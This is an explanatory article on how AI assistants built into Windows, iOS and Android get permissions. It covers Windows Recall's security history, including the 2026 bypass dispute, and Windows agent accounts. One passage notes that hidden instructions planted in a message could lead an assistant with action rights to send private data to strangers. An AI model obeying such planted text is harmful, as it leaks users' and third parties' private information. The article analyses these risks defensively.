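# Permissions, visibility and opt-out for AI assistants built into operating systems

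## What an assistant inside the operating system can see and do

A built-in assistant is an AI assistant that is part of an operating system and has access that ordinary apps do not get by default. Windows has Copilot, the iPhone and the Mac have Siri AI, and Android has Gemini. These assistants answer questions like a chatbot on a website, but they can also read the screen, search the owner's messages and files, and operate other apps. An AI system that works through a task in several such steps is called an agent.

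An assistant's access depends on permissions, the rules by which an operating system lets a program use a resource such as files, the camera or another app. Permissions are much older than AI assistants, and desktop computers and phones handle them differently.

### Desktop and phone permissions

An operating system runs a device's other programs. It divides the processor and memory among them, stores their files and connects them to the keyboard, the camera and the network. Programs normally reach the hardware only by sending a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can deny it.

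Desktop systems separate users from each other much more strictly than they separate programs run by the same user. Each person has a user account, and one account's private files are closed to the others. When someone signs in to Windows, the system creates an access token, a record of who the user is and what rights they hold. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, the programs that the user starts inherit this token, and only administrative rights need separate approval. Users don't need administrative rights to open their own letters and photographs, so a game or a PDF reader they run can usually open those files too.

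This is why malicious software on a desktop often doesn't need to break through any barrier. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Ransomware that rewrites only files the user could rewrite breaks none of the operating system's rules.

Windows has long had privacy switches, but they covered traditional desktop programs poorly. A Microsoft support page warned that such programs would not ask for permission and would not appear in the app lists on the privacy pages. For some kinds of data, its only remedy was not to install or use the program. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) proposed a way to run desktop programs with fewer rights, but developers had to adapt their programs to it, and Microsoft still labelled the feature a preview in December 2025.

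Microsoft promised in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) that Windows would prompt users, "just like on your smartphone", when apps try to access files, the camera or the microphone. It also promised higher standards of transparency for apps and AI agents. The rollout is gradual. On 30 October 2026, a test version of Windows 11 gained separate camera, microphone and location switches for each desktop app (Huculak, 2026, *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade*). Previously, one switch covered all desktop apps. Apps that already had access keep it, and the new switches do not cover files.

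Phones confine each app to its own space, called a sandbox. Android does this by giving every app its own user ID and process, which lets it separate apps with the mechanism originally built to separate users. By default, one app cannot read another's data, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes a similar design for the iPhone, where each app has its own home directory and an app from an outside developer can reach anything else only through services the system provides. Apple also requires the user's permission before an app can access contacts, photos, calendars, the camera or the microphone, and the user can later withdraw it.

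Mayrhofer and colleagues, most of them Google engineers, describe Android's rule as multi-party consent. An action goes ahead only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all agree. When someone sends a photo from one app to another, for example, the first app must offer the photo for sharing, the user must pick the destination, and the second app must accept it. The platform then passes on only that photo.

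The Mac falls between the two. Since macOS 10.15, programs have needed the user's consent to open files in the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders, and users must add a program by hand in the settings to give it access to the whole disk, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*.

### Why an assistant strains both models

At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri looked up the schedule online, suggested dishes from the two countries, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's old messages, and drafted an invitation to a group chat. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out that such tasks require access to the mail, photos, messages and calendar entries that Apple had spent years walling off.

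On the desktop model, such a task is easy because a program with all the user's rights can open nearly everything, but nothing limits the program to that task. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for a new operating system design, describes a mismatch between what users authorise, which is a task, and what operating systems grant, which is access to resources. Someone who asks for a summary of one project's results has authorised only that summary, but the agent's process may hold general rights to read files, use the network and start other programs.

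The phone model, by contrast, assumes that an app is not a fully authorised agent of its user, which is roughly what an assistant is supposed to be. Asking the user to approve every step would fit the model, but people stop reading prompts that come too often. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns of this "approval fatigue" and of users who grant too much. Android's designers prefer a picker, in which the user selects one contact or one file and the app receives only that. This works when the user knows where the item is, but users often want an assistant to find it for them.

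Makers of built-in assistants also write the operating system's permission rules, so they can avoid restrictions that apply to outside developers. Apple doesn't allow a sandboxed Mac app to send commands to arbitrary other apps, use the accessibility interfaces through which one program can operate another, or change other apps' preferences. An assistant needs abilities like these. Apple can build them into the system, but an outside company has to work without the sandbox and ask the user for broad access.

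Before the present assistants existed, Mayrhofer and colleagues wrote that treating Android as a single entity gives it too much power over everyone else, because it is both a party whose consent counts and the agent that enforces consent. They instead treat the platform as many components that restrain one another. For instance, the kernel stops a component that decodes video from opening a file that the user has not made available to it. They concede that some components still preserve the imbalance. The same approach could apply to an assistant, because Android's sandbox also covers the system's own apps. Being built in does not by itself exempt an assistant from the rules, and any exemption would depend on which privileges the maker gives it.

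Critics doubt that operating system makers will be strict with their own assistants. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* argues that an operating system may stop assistant developers from hiding controls, but that a company which makes both "may be tempted to do away with the friction altogether". In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a December 2025 talk that drew on the work of the encrypted messenger Signal, Tiwari and Whittaker say the operating system used to be a largely neutral manager of resources and is becoming an active participant that serves its maker's goals. Operating systems were perhaps less neutral than that, since Android's designers openly take positions on what apps may do. But the company that sets the rules now also has its own product that runs on users' data.

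### Reading, searching and acting

Siri's design combines three kinds of access: to information on the screen, to a searchable index of personal data, and to tools that carry out actions inside apps. A layer that Apple calls the system orchestrator connects them.

**Screen reading** captures what the display shows, as an image or as text. It can work without help from the app that drew the screen, and it picks up whatever is there, including a stranger's email or a bank balance. Windows Recall, which saves screenshots at intervals, is the best-known example.

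**Searching personal data** lets an assistant reach things that are not on the screen. It may open files when it gets a request, or consult a personal index, a searchable store that the system has already built from messages, mail, files and photos. In December 2025, Microsoft announced a test version of Windows with a limited form of this search (Microsoft, 2025). Agents can find and organise local files through a connector to File Explorer with the user's consent, and on some newer PCs they can find a file from a description of it. An index makes search fast, but it also creates a second copy of private information, or at least a digest, that can outlast the original.

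**Taking actions** means changing something, such as sending a message, moving a file or paying for a ticket. The assistant can call a function that an app offers for this purpose, or it can tap and type on the app's screen as a person would. Mistakes are more serious here because other people and companies receive the result.

The combination matters more than any one of the three. An assistant that can search mail but cannot send anything has few ways to leak that mail. If it can also act, a hidden instruction (text that someone plants in a page or message for the assistant to obey) could make it send private data to a stranger.

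### On the device or on a server

An assistant can process a request with a local model, which is stored and runs on the device, or send it to a larger model on a company's servers, and many do both. Siri, for example, sends requests that are too complex for the phone to Apple servers called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that these servers keep no user data and that outside researchers can inspect them.

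Local processing means that fewer outsiders handle the data, but Chung and Badhe (2026) point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that it only determines where the computation happens. A meeting assistant that never contacts a server can still combine a calendar entry with private email and put what it inferred into a message to colleagues. A local index also does not protect people from others who have access to the device, such as an abusive partner who shares it or an employer who administers it.

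Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, checked the public documentation of four components: Apple's interface to its local model, Private Cloud Compute, Android's local Gemini Nano service and Recall. They graded each from 0 to 3 on five criteria. All four got a 1 for limiting what data the component can draw on, because the documents describe broad boundaries but no task-specific limits. The documents left unclear, for all four, whether users get proper notice when a component calls a tool or sends data elsewhere. Chung and Badhe ran no tests on devices, so a low grade may reflect thin documentation rather than weak protection.

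### Opt-in and opt-out

A feature is opt-in if it stays off until the user turns it on, and opt-out if it is on until the user turns it off. One assistant can have both kinds of feature. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* calls the link between Gemini and Android's form-filling service strictly opt-in, but that description doesn't cover Gemini's other features. A choice can also apply to the whole assistant, to one kind of access or to a single app. The user, the app's developer or both may control app exclusion, a setting or programming interface that keeps one app's content away from the assistant.

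### An address in an encrypted chat

Suppose a friend has sent the user an address in an encrypted chat, and the user tells the assistant, "Find the address and book me a ride there." The user could do this in a minute by copying and pasting, but an assistant doing it uses most of the access described so far.

| Step | Access | What the assistant can come across |
|---|---|---|
| Take the request | Microphone or keyboard | The user's words |
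| Identify the friend | Contacts or the list of chats | Other people's names and numbers |
| Find the address | Screen reading, a personal index or control of the chat app | The friend's message and the messages around it |
| Interpret the message | A local model or a server | The same text, possibly now off the device |
| Set the pick-up point | Location | Where the user is |
| Order the car | Control of the ride app, in the user's account | Saved places and past trips |
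| Pay | A stored payment method | Card or account details |
| Finish | Storage on the device or a server | A history of the request, perhaps with the address in it |

The user asked for all this, at least in outline, but the friend did not. End-to-end encryption keeps the network and the chat company from reading a message in transit, but the devices at both ends hold it in readable form. Fortune (2026) reported that a ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages can read messages from people who have never used ChatGPT, because someone they write to has installed the plugin. That plugin comes from an outside company and needs access to the Mac's full disk. A built-in assistant raises the same problem, and there may be no installation to draw attention to it.

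To find the friend's address, the assistant may have read the rest of the conversation, and a copy may stay in an index afterwards. The friend has no say over either, just as they never had a say over whether the user typed the address into the ride app. Android's multi-party consent has no separate place for the friend. The Android party closest to representing them is the chat app's developer, whom Mayrhofer and colleagues treat as standing in for the people who produce content. If an assistant reads the chat from the screen without the developer's agreement, the friend loses that indirect representation too.

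### Six questions to ask of any assistant

Controllability is how far a user can know, limit, stop, undo and remove what an assistant does. Two assistants could both book the ride and differ greatly in this respect. Six questions bring out the differences:

1. **What does the assistant read?** It might be one message, the whole conversation or everything on the screen.
2. **Who grants the access?** The user may have agreed to it, but it could also come from an employer's administrator, from an app's developer or from a default that the maker chose.
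3. **What does the user see?** A prompt beforehand is one possibility and a sign during the work is another. Google says that while Gemini operates an app, the user can watch its progress, and that a notification stays on the screen if they look away.
4. **What does the system record?** It may keep content for the assistant's later use. It may also keep an activity log, a record of what the assistant read or did that a user or administrator can inspect. A log helps the user check up on the assistant, though a detailed one is itself a store of private information.
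5. **How can the user stop the assistant or undo what it did?** The user can cancel a car, perhaps for a fee. Nobody can make the ride company unlearn the address.
6. **What remains after the user turns the assistant off?** Snapshots, an index, summaries and the local model's own files could all still be there. Chung and Badhe propose a test for personal data: plant a note, let the assistant process it, delete it, and then search every store for traces, including summaries, logs and caches.

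## Windows Recall, from its withdrawal in 2024 to the dispute of 2026

Windows Recall keeps a searchable history of what appears on a PC's screen. An assistant usually reads the screen when its user asks about something there, but Recall captures the screen all day so that the user can ask later. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a separate processor for AI models, and it stays off unless the user turns it on.

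Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, planning to have it on by default, but withdrew it within a month after security researchers showed how easily other software could copy its database. Microsoft released a rebuilt version in April 2025. In March 2026, one of those researchers reported a weakness in the new version, and Microsoft replied that what he described was not a vulnerability.

### How Recall works

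Recall takes a snapshot every few seconds, an interval SecurityWeek gave as five seconds in September 2024. Optical character recognition software on the PC then extracts any text in the image and stores it so that the user can search it. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), Recall also keeps the time, the window title, how long the app was in use and, for apps that support it, a link that reopens the same item.

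Recall can also search by meaning, which helps when people remember roughly what they saw but not the exact words. A local model converts images and text into vectors, long lists of numbers that are similar for items with similar meanings. When the user types a description, Recall converts that too and looks for the nearest matches. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* gives the example of someone who was shopping for a red sofa and has forgotten the website. Typing "sofa" should bring up a picture of the page. The user can also scroll back through a timeline.

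All this processing happens on the PC. Microsoft says that neither it nor any other company receives the snapshots, and that Recall does not share them between users of the same PC. Windows may still send some diagnostic data, depending on the user's privacy settings.

Recall's record includes the contents of the pages that someone visited, while a browser history only lists the pages. It can also hold a message that the sender later deleted, or a password that was on the screen for a few seconds. Recall is designed to save all of this without the user having to decide to, which also makes the database worth stealing.

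### The first database and the withdrawal

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to ship it with the first Copilot+ PCs on 18 June. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm that follows the company, says the app had received little or no outside testing because Microsoft wanted to keep it a surprise for the launch.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, obtained Recall before its release and ran it on a PC that lacked the AI processor. His post *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* reported that Recall stored the text from its snapshots in plain, readable form in an ordinary database file in the user's own folder. Several days of use produced only about 90 kilobytes of data, so an intruder with an average broadband connection could copy months of it in seconds. Willison (2024), in *1st June 2024*, likewise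 concluded from Beaumont's post that malicious software could now target a single file.

Microsoft had said that Recall encrypted its data. Beaumont replied that this kind of encryption helps when someone steals the laptop. Once the owner has signed in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malware. This is how desktop permissions work, but Recall gives malware much more to steal. Criminals have long used infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords from infected PCs, and Beaumont expected them to start collecting Recall data too. He tried an off-the-shelf infostealer on his own machine. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the infostealer had taken his Recall data.

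Beaumont also found that a second account on the same PC could open the database, although Microsoft had said that only the user could. Recall captured financial information. It skipped private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Google's Chrome. Messages deleted from WhatsApp or Signal stayed in the database, as did messages set to disappear. Beaumont also objected to calling the feature "optional" when it was on by default and users had to click through the set-up screens to disable it.

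On 5 June, Vumetric's *TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen* (2024) reported on a tool by another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, that automatically extracted the snapshots and their text. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* quotes Hagenah's description, "nothing encrypted, no rocket science needed".

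Both researchers were working with unreleased software, so no customer had yet lost data this way. But Microsoft's response largely confirmed their findings. On 7 June, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would be off by default, that opening it would require an identity check, and that the company had now encrypted the search database.

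Regulators also had questions about Recall, and despite these changes, Microsoft dropped the general release on 13 June, a week before it was planned. Recall was instead to go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft expected this to happen "in the coming weeks", but it took five months. The company published a new design on 27 September and released the first test version on 22 November, with *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (Microsoft, 2024). The test was limited to PCs with Snapdragon processors until 6 December, when Microsoft's *Previewing more Copilot experiences with Windows Insiders in the Dev Channel* (2024) extended it to PCs with AMD and Intel processors.

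In April 2025 Recall reached the last stage of testing before release, ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported, and Microsoft released it generally the same month. Despite the redesign, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned on 14 April that Recall brought "substantial and unacceptable" security, legal and privacy problems, and strongly urged the university's Windows administrators to disable it, according to GeekWire.

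### How the redesign protects stored snapshots

In the first version of Recall, any program running as the user could read the database. The redesign separates Recall's data from the rest of the user's account and from most of Windows.

On a Copilot+ PC, Recall decrypts, searches and processes snapshots only inside a protected area of memory called a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, keeps this area separate from the rest of memory. Administrators cannot look inside, and neither can the Windows kernel, which can normally read all of a PC's memory. The enclave therefore also addresses the threat of malicious software that has taken over Windows itself.

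Each snapshot has its own encryption key. The enclave guards these keys, and they are sealed with a further key from the PC's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores secrets separately from the main processor. The keys stay locked if the PC fails a check for tampering with its startup software. Sealing the keys this way protects the snapshots from a thief who moves the drive to another computer or starts the PC with a doctored system. The keys are also tied to one user's identity, which closes the gap that let Beaumont read the database from a second account.

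Opening Recall now requires a new Windows Hello check, by face, fingerprint or PIN, even if the user has already signed in to the PC. Access expires after a while, and Recall limits how many requests a program can make in quick succession. The check is meant to protect the snapshots if somebody else sits down at an unlocked PC, or if malicious software tries to read them while the user is doing something else.

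Changes to Recall's security settings need the same check. Without it, an intruder who could not read the old snapshots might switch off the filter and wait for new ones. If the enclave detects tampering with the settings, it restores the safe defaults.

Recall's identity check is easier to pass than a purely biometric one. Users must register a face or fingerprint at the start, but afterwards Recall also accepts a PIN. Microsoft says the PIN keeps users from losing their data if the camera or fingerprint reader breaks. Avram Piltch, who tested the preview for Tom's Hardware in December 2024, opened Recall with a four-digit PIN. He could also open the timeline from another computer using the remote-access program TeamViewer.

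This matters most at home, where a partner who knows the PIN can get past the enclave, the chip and the identity check. Beaumont reported that privacy specialists were extremely worried about domestic abuse. The rules for employers are stricter. Microsoft says that a company's administrator can prevent Recall from saving snapshots on a work PC, but only the user can turn saving on.

**How snapshots reach the screen.** People need to see their snapshots, so some data has to leave the enclave. A background program called the Snapshot Service handles this. It runs as a protected process, so Windows shields its memory from other programs, as it does for antivirus software. The Recall app itself, with its timeline and search box, has no such protection. Microsoft calls the app "untrusted" in its description of the design.

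Microsoft says its in-house attack team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, and that an outside security firm did its own tests. Microsoft did not name the firm or say what either group found.

### Limiting and deleting what Recall saves

The rest of the redesign consists of controls over what Recall saves and for how long. If the protections above fail, these controls limit what an intruder can take.

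One of them works without any effort from the user. A filter, on by default, looks for passwords, credit card numbers and national identity numbers, and Recall is supposed to discard any snapshot in which it finds them. The filter uses software from Purview, a Microsoft product that helps companies stop leaks of confidential data. Piltch tried it on several screens in the December 2024 preview:

| What was on the screen | Did Recall save the details? |
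|---|---|
| A card number, user name and password in Notepad, with "Capital One Visa" next to the number | Yes |
| A loan application in PDF form, with a name, date of birth and Social Security number | Yes |
| A web form that Piltch had made, which asked for a credit card number in so many words | Yes |
| The payment pages of two online shops | No, only a blank form or the screens before and after |

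Piltch invented most of the details, but he got the same results with a real card number of his own. He tested only a few cases and designed them to challenge the filter, so they don't show how often it fails in daily use. The cases are still realistic, because people do keep card numbers in text files and fill in loan applications.

Piltch repeated the test for The Register in August 2025, after the general release. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* says that the filter usually worked when the screen showed telltale words such as "password", but still let some sensitive data through. Both tests come from the same journalist, and a larger independent one would be useful. Such a filter would struggle because a row of digits in a text file may be a card number or an order number, and often only the person who typed it knows which. Microsoft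 promises only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such details.

Users can exclude particular apps from Recall, and particular websites in supported browsers. Recall also skips private browsing in those browsers and material under digital rights management, such as copy-protected films. These exclusions are more dependable than the filter because Recall doesn't have to interpret the screen, but the app and website exclusions only work if users think to set them in advance. The other people in a conversation can't set them, which is one reason the messaging app Signal itself blocks Recall.

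An icon near the clock shows when Recall is saving snapshots and lets the user pause it. This helps people who have forgotten that Recall is on, or who never knew because someone else set it up on their account. The icon does not show when a program reads saved snapshots, and Microsoft mentions no other indicator or activity log that would.

Users can delete material that Recall has already saved by choosing a period of time, an app or website, or search results. They can also limit how long Recall keeps snapshots and how much disk space the snapshots use. These controls partly address Beaumont's complaint that deleted messages stayed in the first database indefinitely, but the user has to delete the material or set the limit. Microsoft's description includes nothing that would remove a snapshot of a chat when the sender deletes the message or its timer runs out.

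Users can remove Recall through the list of optional features in Windows. This is for people who worry that, if they only turn Recall off, an update or another person at the PC might turn it back on. Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers* reports that Recall is absent by default on PCs managed by an organisation.

### The dispute of 2026

Hagenah returned to Recall after its release, and on 6 March 2026 he sent a new report to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of security flaws. The report concerned snapshots that the enclave decrypts and releases for display after the user passes the identity check. These snapshots no longer have the enclave's protection, and other software running under the user's account can obtain them without administrator rights. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*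 quotes him as writing that the "vault door is titanium" and "the wall next to it is drywall". This time he had not broken the encryption or the enclave, which he called "rock solid".

Hagenah built a tool to demonstrate this. Once the user has passed the check, the tool can reach older snapshots as well as new ones, according to Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*, which excerpts an Ars Technica report. The tool cannot pass the check by itself. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions*, Hagenah says that it either gets the user to do so or waits until the user opens Recall anyway.

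He also found that, without any identity check, a program can fetch the most recent snapshot and some information about the database, and can delete the user's entire Recall history.

Even by Hagenah's account, the new version is much safer than the first. In 2024, an intruder or someone with another account on the PC could copy the file at any time. The 2026 attack works only if malicious software is already running under the victim's account, and it can get most of the data only if the victim unlocks Recall.

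Microsoft opened a case nine days after the report and closed it on 3 April, with the finding that this was not a vulnerability. It gave three reasons:

- The behaviour fits the design that Microsoft had published in 2024. That document says openly that the Recall app is outside the enclave, and that programs outside it receive data after authorisation.
- Hagenah had not bypassed a security boundary or gained unauthorised access.
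- Access expires after a time, and Recall restricts rapid requests, which limits what a malicious program can do.

The second reason carries most of the weight, and it depends on what a security boundary is.

### What each side means by a security boundary

Microsoft uses the term "security boundary" narrowly. According to Threatpost, a 2018 draft of the company's rules defined a boundary as a "logical separation" between areas of code and data that the system trusts to different degrees. The draft listed eight, including one that protects the kernel from ordinary programs and another that separates people signed in to the same PC. When someone reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it violates the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is serious enough for a security update. According to The Windows Club's *Microsoft's security servicing criteria*, if either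 answer is no, Microsoft normally doesn't release one, though it may consider a fix for the next version of Windows.

The boundary between running programs keeps out only "unauthorized" programs. Desktop programs normally have the same rights as the person who starts them, so on this view the boundary does not protect two programs in one user's account from each other. Windows does isolate some programs within an account, such as sandboxed apps, and has begun to give AI agents their own accounts, but the Recall app is not sandboxed.

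Microsoft argues, roughly, that the boundary that matters is the enclave's, and that it was not breached, because the enclave released data only after the user had proved their identity. In Microsoft's view, software running in the user's account acts with the user's authority, and if some of it is malicious, Recall neither caused that problem nor promised to solve it.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* agrees with Microsoft and says Recall protects data exactly as the company always said it would. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* notes that the tool only makes Windows do things it already does, and suggests that a full fix would probably mean rebuilding the operating system's foundations.

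Hagenah wants the line drawn elsewhere, between the person who looked into the camera and the other programs running under that person's account. This is closer to what security engineers usually call a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parts of a system that trust each other to different degrees. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, Shostack + Friends notes that Microsoft's rules use "security boundary" where it would normally say "trust boundary", and questions whether the difference is meaningful. It may be in Recall's case, because Microsoft's design document calls the app untrusted. Data therefore crosses a trust boundary on its way to the screen, whether or not Microsoft has promised to protect it beyond that point.

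In Microsoft's favour, the document mentions "malicious queries" and claims only to limit their impact, so the company evidently foresaw them. But it also says that the only information to leave the enclave is what the user requests "when actively using Recall". An ordinary reader would consider that untrue if another program makes the request. The document also says that the time limit "restricts" attempts by hidden malware to "ride along" with a user's identity check, and Hagenah did something very close to that.

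The time limit does "restrict" malicious programs, which is a weaker claim than "prevents". A program can't unlock Recall once and keep reading for days. But Hagenah reports that he could extract the full contents of the database, and text takes up so little space that a short session may well be long enough to copy it. The limit would give more protection if each session opened only the snapshots that the user had searched for.

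Microsoft's broader argument, that anything running in the signed-in account counts as the user, is also weaker for Recall than for most of Windows. It is an awkward argument for the company to make, because it built the enclave and added a second check after being signed in had turned out to be poor protection for a record of everything on the screen. Malicious software in someone's account can already do a lot of harm, including taking its own pictures of the screen, but those pictures start on the day of the infection, while Recall's may go back for months.

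Microsoft's decision is therefore consistent with its own rules, but those rules determine only whether the company owes its customers a security update, not whether the snapshots are safe from malicious software after the user opens Recall. The two sides hardly disagree about the snapshots' safety, since Thurrott, who defends Microsoft, also accepts that a malicious app can get at the data.

A partial remedy seems possible. Hagenah wants Microsoft to secure the delivery of the data and the program that displays it, according to Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws*. Windows already has protections of this kind, and the Snapshot Service uses one. They wouldn't stop malicious software from capturing a snapshot on screen while the user views it, but they could make it much harder to steal the rest of the archive.

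Microsoft's reasons fit poorly with the functions that need no identity check. The design document says that snapshots are available "only after you authenticate", and an authorisation cannot expire if the program never needed one. iTnews describes these findings as outside the report that Hagenah had submitted, so the ruling of 3 April may not cover them. The practical harm from one recent snapshot is small, since a program that can fetch it could probably capture the screen anyway. Deletion without an identity check may matter more, because it could destroy a history that the user wanted to keep and, as iTnews points out, hamper a forensic investigation after a break-in.

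### Context Vault

By the time of the dispute, Microsoft apparently had its own doubts about Recall. In January 2026, the technology writer Mauro Huculak reported that the company was rethinking the feature because it had not delivered the experience Microsoft intended. In October, the site Windows Latest found an unlisted entry in Microsoft's app store for a possible alternative, a program called Context Vault, code-named Project Pantheon.

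Context Vault saves only what the user gives it. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) lists web pages, files, screenshots, copied text, audio and video as material it can save. The user can add these from the Share menu, the clipboard, a browser extension and several other places, and sort them into collections. An AI model then answers questions about the material, summarises it or uses it to draft something new. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* points out that Recall is part of Windows, while people would have to find and install Context Vault themselves. It adds that the first reactions were still rather negative.

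Adding items by hand deals with several of Recall's problems. There is less need for a filter to guess what is sensitive, because a password that appears briefly on the screen is never saved. A friend's message is saved only if the user chooses it, though the friend still has no say. A stolen collection would also reveal much less than stolen screenshots taken every few seconds.

Context Vault gives up most of what made Recall useful, which was finding things that nobody thought to save, like the website with the sofa. Users of Context Vault have to know at the time that they will want something later, and anyone who is good at that can already use bookmarks and folders. The app adds a better way to search and summarise the collection. The test version was still rough, with some wrong names for collections and few tools for managing large ones.

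Context Vault may also give up local processing. The version that Huculak describes can use AI models in the cloud, so it doesn't need a Copilot+ PC, and WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) calls it a cloud program. It also includes a connection that would let other companies' AI tools, such as Claude and Cursor, read what the user has saved. Recall's designers tried to keep the data on one PC and share as little of it as possible. Context Vault stores less data, but more companies might handle it.

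Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Context Vault will be released. Huculak found no evidence that it will replace Recall, and *Windows 11* (2026), a German news item from November, says that Microsoft apparently plans to offer Recall more widely after some changes. Microsoft has reportedly considered protecting Context Vault with encryption, Windows Hello and separate access controls for each app, but has not confirmed any of them for a public release.

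## Agents with their own accounts on Windows 11

Microsoft's next project after Recall, which records what its user does on a PC, was an agent that performs tasks there. In October 2025 the company announced that Copilot Actions, which could already book restaurant tables and order groceries on websites, would also work with the files and apps on a PC. It looks at the screen and clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) suggested using it to sort holiday photos or extract information from a PDF.

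Microsoft gave this agent its own account, as if it were another person using the PC. Desktop operating systems isolate users from each other much more strongly than they isolate one user's programs, so the separate account restricts the agent more than running it as an ordinary program in the user's account would.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced four principles. Agents get accounts distinct from the user's. They start with few permissions and gain others only when the user grants them. They must carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so that Windows can block an agent that turns out to be malicious or badly made. Windows should also help agents collect data only for clearly defined purposes.

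### One switch for everyone on the PC

The agent features depend on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. The setting lets Windows create the accounts and workspaces that agents such as Copilot Actions use, but contains no AI itself. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to every user of the PC, including other administrators.

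Microsoft's October announcement listed this switch under "User Control", which is accurate for a PC with one owner. On a family computer, one person with administrator rights decides for everybody, and a teenager with a standard account can't turn the feature on. The others still don't have to use an agent, but Microsoft describes no way to enable the setting for only one user.

### A separate account and desktop

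Once the setting is on, Windows can give an agent a standard account, which has no administrative rights. The apps the agent operates also run under this account. Windows can therefore apply different rules to the agent than to the user, and can distinguish the agent's file changes from the user's.

The agent works in an agent workspace, which in the preview is a separate Windows session, much like the one Windows opens when a second person signs in without the first signing out. The session has its own desktop, where the agent can open windows and click while the user keeps working. The agent sees little of the user's desktop. Microsoft chose a session over a full virtual machine, which simulates a second computer, because a session uses less memory and processing power for common tasks.

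Some early faults showed that Windows treated the agent as another user. People who tried to shut down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation could get a warning that somebody else was still using it and might lose unsaved work. The PC also did not go to sleep while a Copilot conversation was open.

By default, the agent can use any app that is available to all users of the PC. Anyone who wants to keep the agent from using an app has to install that app for particular users only. This control is awkward because people would have to think of it when they install the app, and many don't know which kind of installation they chose.

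Microsoft says that the workspace is built on recognised security boundaries, and that it will handle flaws in them under its usual rules for fixes. Recall's display app has no such promise. In the Recall dispute, the company could argue that the malicious program and the Recall app both acted for the same signed-in user. That argument would be hard to make about an agent that broke out of its own account and opened the user's private files. But the promise only covers agents that get past their limits, and an agent can do a lot of damage with files it has permission to use.

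### Six folders, all or none

An agent account has limited access to the user's profile, the part of the disk where Windows keeps one person's files and settings. Agents can request access to six folders there: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

In the first preview, the main switch also governed these folders. If an agent needed them, Windows granted it the right to read and change their contents, and a user who objected had to turn the whole feature off. From December 2025, newer test versions asked for consent for each agent. A settings page for the agent now offers three choices:

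- **Allow always:** the agent can open the six folders whenever it needs to.
- **Ask every time:** Windows shows a prompt whenever the agent needs the folders.
- **Never allow:** Windows refuses.

In *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access*, TechRadar welcomed this as a clarification that should calm some fears. It was also a change for testers, since older versions didn't offer the choice. TechRadar also noticed the main gap, which is that a user can allow one agent and refuse another, but can't give an agent the Documents folder without the other five. The page has no read-only option either. A user who wants an agent to sort their photos therefore has to let it read and change their tax returns, if they keep those in Documents.

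Users can work around this by moving private files out of the six folders to elsewhere in their profile. A public folder would not work, because agents can open any folder that all signed-in users can open, regardless of the settings. An expert might also be able to share a single folder with the agent. Microsoft's October announcement says that people can share files with an agent account as they would with a relative or colleague who uses the same PC, but it does not explain how to do this while refusing access on the settings page.

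The preview falls short of Microsoft's own principles. On its support page, Microsoft says that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and that users approve all requests for their data as well as the actions an agent takes. Access to six folders at once is not very granular, and "Allow always" has no time limit. Microsoft has said it will add finer controls before general release.

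### Connectors

An agent that clicks through an app can do whatever the app's buttons do. A more orderly alternative is a connector, a piece of software that gives agents a list of functions in an app or in Windows itself, such as file search. Windows connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools, and Windows keeps a registry of the connectors on the PC.

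Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes a layer of software through which agents reach connectors. In this layer, Windows can ask for consent, record what happens and enforce rules. By default, the registry shows agents only connectors that are properly signed and declare the capabilities they need. Developers can relax these checks on their own machines for testing.

Since December 2025, connectors in the registry have also run inside the agent workspace by default. Windows asks the user for permission before an agent uses them. The user can also choose which connectors to enable on the agent's settings page, so users have finer control over connectors than over folders.

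### Watching the agent and checking its work

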